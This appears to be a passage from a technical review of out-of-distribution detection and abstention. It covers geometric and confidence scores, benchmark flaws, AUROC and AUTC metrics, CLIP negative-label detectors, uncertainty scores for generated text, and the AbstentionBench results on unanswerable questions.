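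Several of these scores are geometric. Class-typical matching measures the angle between an input's feature vector and the closest class weight vector. The fDBD score measures how far the feature vector lies from the boundaries between classes, relative to its distance from the average training example. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to training examples on which the classifier was confident. The kernel PCA score measures how badly a curved surface fitted to the training features reproduces the input's feature vector. GradNorm instead uses the size of a gradient at the last layer, which depends on both the features and the class probabilities.

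Confidence scores did best at finding mistakes, but on the convolutional network, geometric scores improved relative to them as the OOD images became less familiar. The energy score and the maximum logit did well on near OOD images, perhaps partly because mislabelled ID images were excluded. Krumpl and colleagues found that confidence scores lose the most performance when those images are included.

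The studies also define "near" and "far" differently. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP, a network trained on both images and text, to group the datasets by distance from the training set. For CIFAR-10, this put house numbers in the middle group and photographs of scenes in the far group, whereas house numbers are in OpenOOD's far group.

The number of classes also affected how well Monte Carlo dropout worked. This method approximates Bayesian inference by switching off random units in the network and averaging the predictions over many runs, 50 in this study. With the best combination of score and training method in each case, dropout made the AUGRC for ID mistakes 16% worse on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but 6% better on TinyImageNet, which has 200.

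### Why the best detector changes

Among Krumpl and colleagues' networks, higher accuracy went with better OOD detection only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below it had been through adversarial training, which reduces accuracy, so the positive correlation may partly reflect that one method.

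Some training methods that raise accuracy also remove the patterns that detectors rely on. MixUp, for example, trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logit, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more. SCALE and ReAct worked at or near their best on the original network but much less well on some of the networks trained differently. They were probably developed on networks trained in the standard way, and that training partly produces the activation patterns they use. GRAM lost only 1.7 percentage points on average when the training changed.

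In an analysis of variance by Krumpl and colleagues, the type of OOD input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector explained 21%, more than either the network or the detector did alone. Leaving out the near OOD datasets, on which most detectors struggle, raised the pairing's share to 33%.

The results above are all for one architecture. Yang, Kim and Bahk compared CORE, which scores confidence and the residual separately, with 16 existing scores on five networks. The table gives AUROCs for five of those 16 scores, averaged over eight OOD datasets.

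| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |

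The nearest-neighbour score is the best of the five on ResNet-18 and worse than chance on ViT-B/16. The plain Mahalanobis score is the worst on both ResNets and the second best on Swin-B. The energy score is never the best, but it never falls below 0.77.

Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores such as nearest neighbour and GRAM for networks with unusual training, because these scores rely less on particular activation patterns. The ResNet-50 results fit this advice, but across architectures the confidence scores were more consistent, and the nearest-neighbour score did worse than guessing on ViT-B/16. Mahalanobis++ did well on all five networks here, so normalised distances are a reasonable first choice, though the earlier results for individual transformers show that normalisation sometimes makes detection worse.

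Activation shaping (ASH) suits networks in which most activations are zero, as is often the case with ReLU units. Transformer features are spread more evenly, and Yang, Kim and Bahk report that ASH's performance fell almost to chance on ViT-B/16.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain their results by "neural collapse", a state that classifiers approach late in training. The feature vectors of each class cluster tightly around their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and each class's weight vector lines up with its mean. In this state, an ID input points almost exactly along one of the weight vectors, while OOD inputs are likely to fall in the gaps between them, so measuring the angle to the nearest weight vector should work well. Class-typical matching did well on the convolutional network trained on TinyImageNet, which came close to this state, and contributed less on the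 fine-tuned transformer, which was further from it.

I find this explanation plausible, but two networks are weak evidence for it. They differed in both architecture and pre-training, so we can't tell which difference prevented the collapse. The explanation also assumes that OOD inputs fall in the gaps, but in Li and colleagues' experiment, dogs landed among the cats.

### A test on materials

The studies above all use image classifiers. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tests whether the same kinds of detector work on networks that predict the properties of materials, such as the refractive index or stiffness of a crystal. Chemists use such predictions to choose which candidates to simulate or synthesise, and the most interesting candidates are often unlike the known ones.

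The networks represent a crystal as a graph of atoms. Yu and colleagues combined five prediction tasks with four network designs and 15 rules for dividing the materials by chemical composition or crystal structure. For example, one rule separates carbides from all other materials, and another separates cubic crystals. The larger group became the ID data and the smaller one the OOD data. They removed settings with too few OOD materials, which left 264.

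All 15 unsupervised detectors had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. The best, cosine similarity to the nearest training example, had a mean AUROC of 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the settings.

The task differs from image classification in ways that make the detectors less effective. These networks output a number instead of choosing a class, so there are no class probabilities or logits from which to compute a confidence score. ViM loses its energy term and keeps only the residual. The features also may not form clusters, because the networks are not trained to separate classes. Yu and colleagues tested only scores computed from the features, so their result does not cover ensembles or other ways of estimating the uncertainty of a predicted number.

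Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled ID and OOD examples to test whether the features distinguished the two. These classifiers reached an AUROC of nearly 1 in several settings, but their median AUROCs were also about 0.50. In a typical setting, even a classifier trained on the OOD materials could not pick them out from the features. A better score computed from the same features would not help there; only a different network or different training could.

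They label two of the five tasks as cases where the features contain a usable signal that the detectors miss. That label depends on comparing the linear classifier with the average detector. Comparing the classifier with the cosine score instead brings the gap in both tasks below their cut-off of 0.05.

The choice of OOD data explains some of the failure. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's predictions were no worse for the OOD materials than for the ID ones. A network can process cubic crystals like any others because their shape has little effect on the property it predicts, and a user may not want a warning about them. Where the predictions were worse, the AUROC of the distance and density scores rose with the size of the error. Abstaining on the materials with the most suspicious scores removed more large errors than abstaining at random, but the best detector closed only 37% of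 the gap between random and ideal abstention.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Some poor results come from flaws in the test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports that the makers of NINCO found objects from ImageNet classes in more than half of the images in some widely used OOD datasets for ImageNet. Suppose exactly half of an OOD dataset shows ID classes and looks just like the ID images. A perfect detector ranks the genuine OOD images below every ID image but can't distinguish the rest from ID images, so its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Its FPR95 is 47.5%, because it correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled half. If the two collections also differed in image quality, a detector that responded to that difference could score higher.

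*Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a different mistake, which Balachandran found while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, so it usually ranked OOD documents as more plausible than ID ones. The OOD class was memos, but memos were in both the network's training data and the examples that defined what the detector treated as familiar, so it was right to accept them.

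He corrected the test in two ways. Using advertisements, which the network had never seen, as the OOD class raised the AUROC to 0.936 without retraining. Keeping memos as the OOD class but deleting them from the training data and retraining the network raised it to 0.911. The ordinary Mahalanobis score also improved from 0.555 to 0.937, and the nearest-neighbour score from 0.634 to 0.924.

Balachandran proposes a check for this mistake that needs no retraining. A network trained on memos usually separates them well from other documents, so a linear classifier given the labels should have an AUROC close to 1. If it does, yet every unsupervised detector scores below 0.65, the tester should suspect that the OOD class was in the training data. In a trial on tests known to be contaminated or clean, the check flagged 18 of the 20 contaminated tests and 1 of the 32 clean ones.

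He then applied it to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which he considers hard rather than contaminated. The mistake is therefore a greater risk for people who build their own tests by setting aside a class than for those who use the standard datasets.

Tuning more commonly inflates test results. A detector with adjustable settings will look better if the tester chooses them using the same OOD images as the final test. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) note this in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, citing earlier criticism of the practice. Choosing settings on separate validation images avoids the worst of this bias, but it still gives adjustable methods an advantage if a real user would have no OOD images. For example, Krumpl and colleagues tried seven settings of SCALE on each network,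 while the maximum probability and the energy score had nothing to tune.

### What the AUROC hides

A perfect AUROC means that some cut-off separates the ID inputs from the OOD inputs, but that cut-off may be hard to find. The two invented detectors below both have an AUROC of 1.

| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores | False alarms at cut-off 0.50 | False alarms at cut-off 0.60 | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
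| Wide gap | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Narrow gap | 0.53, 0.55, 0.57 | 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 | 0% | 100% | 0.45 |

The last column is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed to measure this difference. It requires scores between 0 and 1. The tester plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the cut-off, then averages the areas under the two curves. Lower is better, and a detector whose scores carry no information gets 0.5.

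In one simulated comparison, two detectors both had an AUROC of 0.955, but their AUTCs were 0.43 and 0.19. The detector with the AUTC of 0.43 gave most inputs scores within a small part of the range. Averaged over all cut-offs, its false alarm rate was 1% and its miss rate was 86%.

The AUTC has a simpler form. The area under the false alarm curve equals 1 minus the mean ID score, and the area under the miss curve equals the mean OOD score, so

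AUTC = ½ (1 − (mean ID score − mean OOD score)).

AUTC depends only on the distance between two average scores and ignores how much the scores overlap. In one of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' examples, the detector with the higher AUROC (0.990 against 0.985) has the worse AUTC (0.271 against 0.209).

A more serious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that rescaling the scores changes the AUTC. Stretching the narrow detector's scores so that 0.43 becomes 0 and 0.57 becomes 1 cuts its AUTC from 0.45 to 0.14, although the detector would make the same decisions if the designer converted the cut-off too. Energy and distance scores have no natural range from 0 to 1, so their AUTC depends on how the tester converts them. The width of the gap in the original units matters little to designers who set the cut-off at a quantile of calibration scores, as described earlier. It matters more if they choose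 a round number by hand, or if the scores drift by a fixed amount after calibration.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also point out that the AUTC gives false alarms and misses equal weight, and that it rewards scores near 0 and 1 even when a more moderate score would better reflect the probability that an input is OOD. They recommend also reporting the error rates at a fixed cut-off. The tester should use the same cut-off for every OOD dataset and choose it without looking at the test images, since a deployed system has only one cut-off for all inputs.

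FPR95 can also mislead because researchers define it differently. The definition given earlier counts ID inputs as the positives, but some researchers count OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Which detector ranks higher can depend on the definition. For the pair with the AUROC of 0.955, the squeezed detector is worse by the first definition, at 30.5% against 26.0%, and better by the second, at 15.9% against 17.8%.

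### Deliberately altered inputs

An attacker can change a photograph slightly so that it looks the same to a person but the classifier mislabels it. Unlike the OOD inputs in the other tests, the changed image shows a familiar class, but a system should still abstain on it.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested post-hoc detectors on images altered by ten kinds of attack, using four ImageNet classifiers. Several established detectors were hardly better than guessing on at least one classifier, and different detectors failed on different classifiers. An attack can change the classifier's label while barely changing the energy score or the distance to the training examples.

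Their own detector combines three signals: the energy score after subtracting each class's average logit, an estimate of the smallest feature change that would alter the classifier's decision, and a comparison of the predictions for the original image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy. It gives more weight to signals outside their usual range for ID images. This partly avoids the problem with CORE's plain sum, in which one normal-looking signal can hide an abnormal one.

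TriScore had the highest average AUROC on all four classifiers in a comparison with 15 other detectors. It ranked first by AUROC in 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and classifier, but in only 19 by FPR95. The gain seems to come from using several signals, since Gursoy and Mansard did not trace it to any single one when they tested TriScore with parts removed.

The test was non-adaptive, so the attacks were designed to fool the classifier without taking the detector into account. An attacker who knew about TriScore could look for an alteration that changes the label but keeps all three signals normal, and the test did not measure how hard that would be. The earlier experiments on outlier exposure give reason for caution, because an attack aimed directly at the detector's score pushed the AUROC far below chance. Gursoy and Mansard do not claim certified robustness, so an adaptive attack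 is the obvious next test.

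## Detection and abstention in language and vision-language models

Most of the detectors described so far compare an input with a training set that the designer can inspect. But a designer who builds on a large pre-trained model can rarely check whether its training data included pictures of airplanes, let alone a particular question. CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text, was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and the developers of many language models disclose little about their training data.

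### Outside the task, not the training data

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that the traditional definition of OOD doesn't work for CLIP because the model already has broad knowledge. Under the new definition, an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. An airplane is OOD for a user who lists "cat" and "dog", even if CLIP's training data contained a million airplanes. If the user adds "airplane" to the list, the same image becomes in-distribution, although the model has not changed. For language models, OOD is often defined relative to a fine-tuning set. A legal contract can be OOD for a model fine-tuned to summarise news articles, even if the model's original training data included contracts.

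The user also decides how fine the distinctions should be. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. Each dog breed is then a hundredth as common as each cat breed, so a density model that tracks breeds assigns a typical dog a hundredth of the plausibility of a typical cat. That ranking is useless to a user who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats.

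Pre-training data still affect test results under the new definition. When Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for the best models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the OOD images, although their accuracy on familiar classes was close to that of other strong models. A good result may therefore reflect earlier exposure to the test images, which a tester cannot rule out when the training data are secret.

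### Matching an image to class names

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) introduced maximum concept matching (MCM), a zero-shot detector, meaning that it needs no training images of the classes. MCM uses CLIP, which has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. CLIP's training pulls each image's vector towards that of its caption.

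The detector puts each class name into a sentence, such as "this is a photo of a husky", and computes the vector for each sentence. It then takes the cosine similarity s_i between the image's vector and each sentence's vector, and applies softmax with a temperature τ:

score = largest e^(s_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_j/τ).

The system flags the image if this score is below the cut-off and otherwise answers with the most similar class. Ming and colleagues set the cut-off to accept 95% of in-distribution images, which requires having some of those images.

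Suppose the user lists husky, malamute and teapot, and CLIP gives the following invented similarities. The last two columns are for words the user did not list.

| Photograph | Husky | Malamute | Teapot | Airplane | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sled dog | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Airplane | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

At a temperature of 1, the sled dog scores e^0.30/(e^0.30 + e^0.29 + e^0.15) = 0.351 and the airplane scores 0.342. Both scores are close to one third, but the sled dog correctly ranks higher. At a temperature of 0.01, the sled dog scores 0.73 and the airplane 0.96, so the order reverses, because malamute is a close runner-up for the sled dog. Ming and colleagues used a temperature of 1 unless they stated otherwise. As with ODIN, the score at a high temperature ranks images by how far the top value is above the average.

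Softmax helps detect OOD images with CLIP, although it often hurts detection with ordinary classifiers. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Training pushes an ordinary classifier's correct logit far above the rest, and softmax then exaggerates the classifier's confidence. CLIP's similarities stay close together, and for OOD images they are nearly equal across the class names, so softmax brings out a difference between in-distribution and OOD images that the top similarity alone can hide. Ming and colleagues prove that softmax at a high enough temperature misses no more OOD images than the raw top similarity does. The proof assumes that an OOD image's second-highest similarity exceeds the remaining ones by less than a fixed amount on average.

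Detection gets harder as the list of classes grows, presumably because a longer list is more likely to contain a name that roughly fits any given photograph. The average FPR95 rose from 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes to 32.6% with 100.

### Adding negative labels

MCM does not use the fact that CLIP also recognises things the user has not listed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) exploit this in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. Their method, NegLabel, takes thousands of words from a large corpus, choosing ones whose meanings are far from the class names. If A is the sum of e^(s/τ) over the class names and B the same sum over the negative labels, the score is

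A/(A + B).

The full method splits the negative labels into groups and averages the score over them.

With "airplane" and "bicycle" as negative labels and a temperature of 0.01, the sled dog image scores almost exactly 1 and the airplane image about 0.00002. Uncertainty between husky and malamute no longer lowers the score, because A includes both. The score therefore avoids one of the main faults of confidence scores, which is that they can be low for a familiar input just because its label is uncertain.

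The negative labels stand in for the OOD distribution, so the choice of words matters. Suppose a photograph of a wolf has similarities of 0.28 to "husky" and 0.27 to "malamute", and low similarities to everything else in the table, so that its score is almost 1. Adding "wolf" as a negative label, with a similarity of 0.31, would reduce the score to 0.06. But a rule that selects words far from the class names may well leave out "wolf" when "husky" is a class.

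Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, measured how much NegLabel's performance depends on the corpus that supplies its negative labels. With words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, NegLabel missed 1.9% of the plants and animals in iNaturalist at the usual cut-off. With a list of common English words, it missed 65.4%, probably because the list includes few names of species. Its average FPR95 over four OOD datasets rose from 25.4% to 48.1%, which is worse than using no negative labels.

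Their own method addresses the opposite error, in which a supposed negative label describes one of the classes. If the list included "canine" with a similarity of 0.29 to the sled dog, the sled dog's score would fall from almost 1 to 0.79. Peng and colleagues assume that a share π of the corpus is related to the classes and the rest is truly negative. The average of e^(s/τ) over the truly negative words is then

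(average over the corpus − π × average over related words)/(1 − π).

The method sets π to 0.5 and imitates related words by adding slight noise to the vectors of the class names. For example, if the two averages are 5 and 8, the result is 2.

The noise is so small that this correction can hardly change the ranking of the images. The correction subtracts nearly a fixed multiple of A from the denominator, and the score A/(A + B − cA) ranks images by A/B for any constant c that keeps the denominator positive. The improvement probably comes mostly from the choice of words, since the new method takes words from the densest parts of the corpus instead of choosing the ones farthest from the class names.

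The next table gives averages for all 1,000 ImageNet classes against iNaturalist, textures and two collections of scenes. Every detector uses the same version of CLIP.

| Detector | Information beyond the class names | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | None | 0.796 | 82.2% |
| MCM | None | 0.908 | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | Corpus of words | 0.942 | 25.4% |
| Debiased NegLabel | Corpus of words | 0.945 | 22.4% |
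| NegPrompt | A few ID images | 0.948 | 23.0% |
| CSP | Corpus of words | 0.958 | 17.5% |
| AdaNeg | Corpus of words and test images | 0.967 | 18.9% |

Peng and colleagues report a new state of the art, but their comparison omits CSP and AdaNeg, which do better in the figures that Lu and colleagues collected. AdaNeg refines its negative labels during testing, using images that are likely OOD. Its decisions therefore depend on the other inputs it receives, as do those of the self-updating detectors discussed under cut-offs.

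Negative labels also help a detector accept familiar classes whose appearance has changed. NegLabel had an AUROC of 0.945 when the ID images were drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, compared with 0.767 for MCM.

These tests may be too easy. Miyai and colleagues warn that the OOD images in the common ImageNet benchmark differ widely in meaning from the ID classes, and note that newer tests split ImageNet itself into ID and OOD classes. The choice of model also matters. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) notes that work on MCM and NegLabel improves detection within a given test but does not compare how different pre-trained models recognise the same concepts.

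### Scores for generated text

A language model that writes free text assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, not to each class in a fixed list. Multiplying these probabilities gives the sequence likelihood. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a likelihood of 0.36. An answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a likelihood of 0.12, so it ranks lower even though its tokens are more probable on average. Ranking by the geometric mean of the token probabilities reverses the order, with 0.71 for the short answer and 0.90 for the long one. Perplexity, the usual measure, is the reciprocal of this mean.

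The likelihood a language model assigns to a question is a density score, and it can be high for simple or repetitive text on any subject. The likelihood it assigns to its answer is closer to a confidence score, and it can be low for a correct answer that the model could have worded in many other ways.

Embedding distance instead uses the model's internal vectors for the text. Jie Ren and colleagues applied it to summarisation and translation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022). They adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance, with general text as the background, and found it much better than perplexity at detecting OOD inputs. For "selective generation", in which the system withholds outputs that are likely to be poor, they scored each output by the sum of its percentile ranks on distance and perplexity. The method suits a system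 with one task, because the designer has a set of typical inputs to measure from, but a general-purpose assistant has no obvious equivalent.

A third approach samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they agree. The detector groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If ten samples fall into groups of six, two and two, the largest group has a share of 0.6 and the entropy over the groups is 0.95 nats. Grouping prevents differences in wording from counting as disagreement, but the method requires generating ten answers instead of one, and a mistake repeated in every sample gets a perfect agreement score.

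A language model with a fixed set of labels still produces confidence scores, but the earlier experiment on sentence pairs shows how poorly they can work. Li and colleagues' model, BART, was 96.3% accurate on test pairs from MultiNLI, the dataset it was trained on. On the caption-based pairs from SNLI, its confidence scores worked no better at the usual cut-off than random numbers would.

Li and colleagues write that FPR95 exceeded 92% on QNLI, whose pairs are adapted from question answering, but the highest figure in their table is 88.4%. The experiment did not test likelihood, embedding distance or agreement.

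### Unfamiliar, unanswerable and wrong

An image from a new class is both unfamiliar to a cat-and-dog classifier and impossible for it to label correctly. A question to a language model can have one of these properties without the other.

| Question | Familiar kind of question? | Answerable as asked? | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dose of 5 mg/kg for a dog whose weight is missing | Yes | No | Ask for the weight |
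| A routine sum on which the model slips | Yes | Yes | Check the working or abstain |
| A puzzle in an invented notation, with all the rules given, that the model can solve | No | Yes | Answer |

An ideal detector of unfamiliar questions would flag only the puzzle, which is the only question the model should answer. Comparing several sampled answers could reveal the slip if the model does not repeat it every time, but would reveal the missing weight only if the samples assumed different weights.

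The example of the dog's medicine comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who built *AbstentionBench* to test how language models handle unanswerable questions. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made three more from popular mathematics and science tests by copying each suitable problem and deleting everything before its final question. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or ask about events after the model's training. Others leave out necessary facts or do not make clear what the user wants.

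The benchmark counts a response as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, says what is missing or declines to give a definite answer. A smaller language model classifies the responses, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample. If it mislabels abstentions and answers at the same rate, the measured differences between models are too small, and a true gap of 25 percentage points would be measured as 19. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains. Models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

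No model was best on every dataset. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two models before and after fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning. The fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where accuracy improved. The models often invented facts that were missing from the questions. Raising the reasoning limit for one of the fine-tuned models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Adjusting the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

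A separate comparison of successive training stages suggests one cause. Abstention mostly improved while the Tülu 3 models learned from example answers and human preferences, except on questions with missing facts. It fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards encourage definite answers. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, abstaining never scores higher than guessing. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would make abstaining the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

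Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a claim about reasoning in general. All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them, so the 24% is not an estimate for current systems.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable, but did not abstain when it wasn't. At least part of the failure therefore comes from how the models decide whether to answer, rather than from a lack of information.

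### A score or a decision

A single score works best when the alternatives are fixed. The CLIP results support ranking images by one score when a user has listed the classes and the system only has to answer or flag the image. Ren and colleagues' results support a similar approach for summarisation and translation, although they needed two scores to select good outputs.

A system should ask for a missing weight, correct a false premise, and give several views on a matter of opinion, but a single low score can't indicate which response an open-ended question needs. Questions about recent events are especially hard to detect with a score. A model asked who holds an office may assign high likelihood to the name that was correct during training and give that name in every sample. To abstain, it has to take account of when its training ended. On one set of questions about recent events, Kirichenko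 and colleagues found that models with more accurate answers tended to abstain less.

They did raise abstention with a system prompt, a standing instruction that described when not to answer, and precision did not fall much. But they doubt that this fixes how the models reason about uncertainty. A model can also be asked to state its confidence. Studies they cite found that such statements are often unreliable and generalise poorly, though fine-tuning can improve them. A stated probability is still a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off for abstaining.

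*AbstentionBench* records whether a model abstained, but does not measure how well any internal signal ranks answerable questions above unanswerable ones. Two models with the same recall could therefore need different fixes. If the ranking is good, a prompt or a better cut-off may be enough, but if the model represents a missing fact the same way as a stated one, it needs further training.
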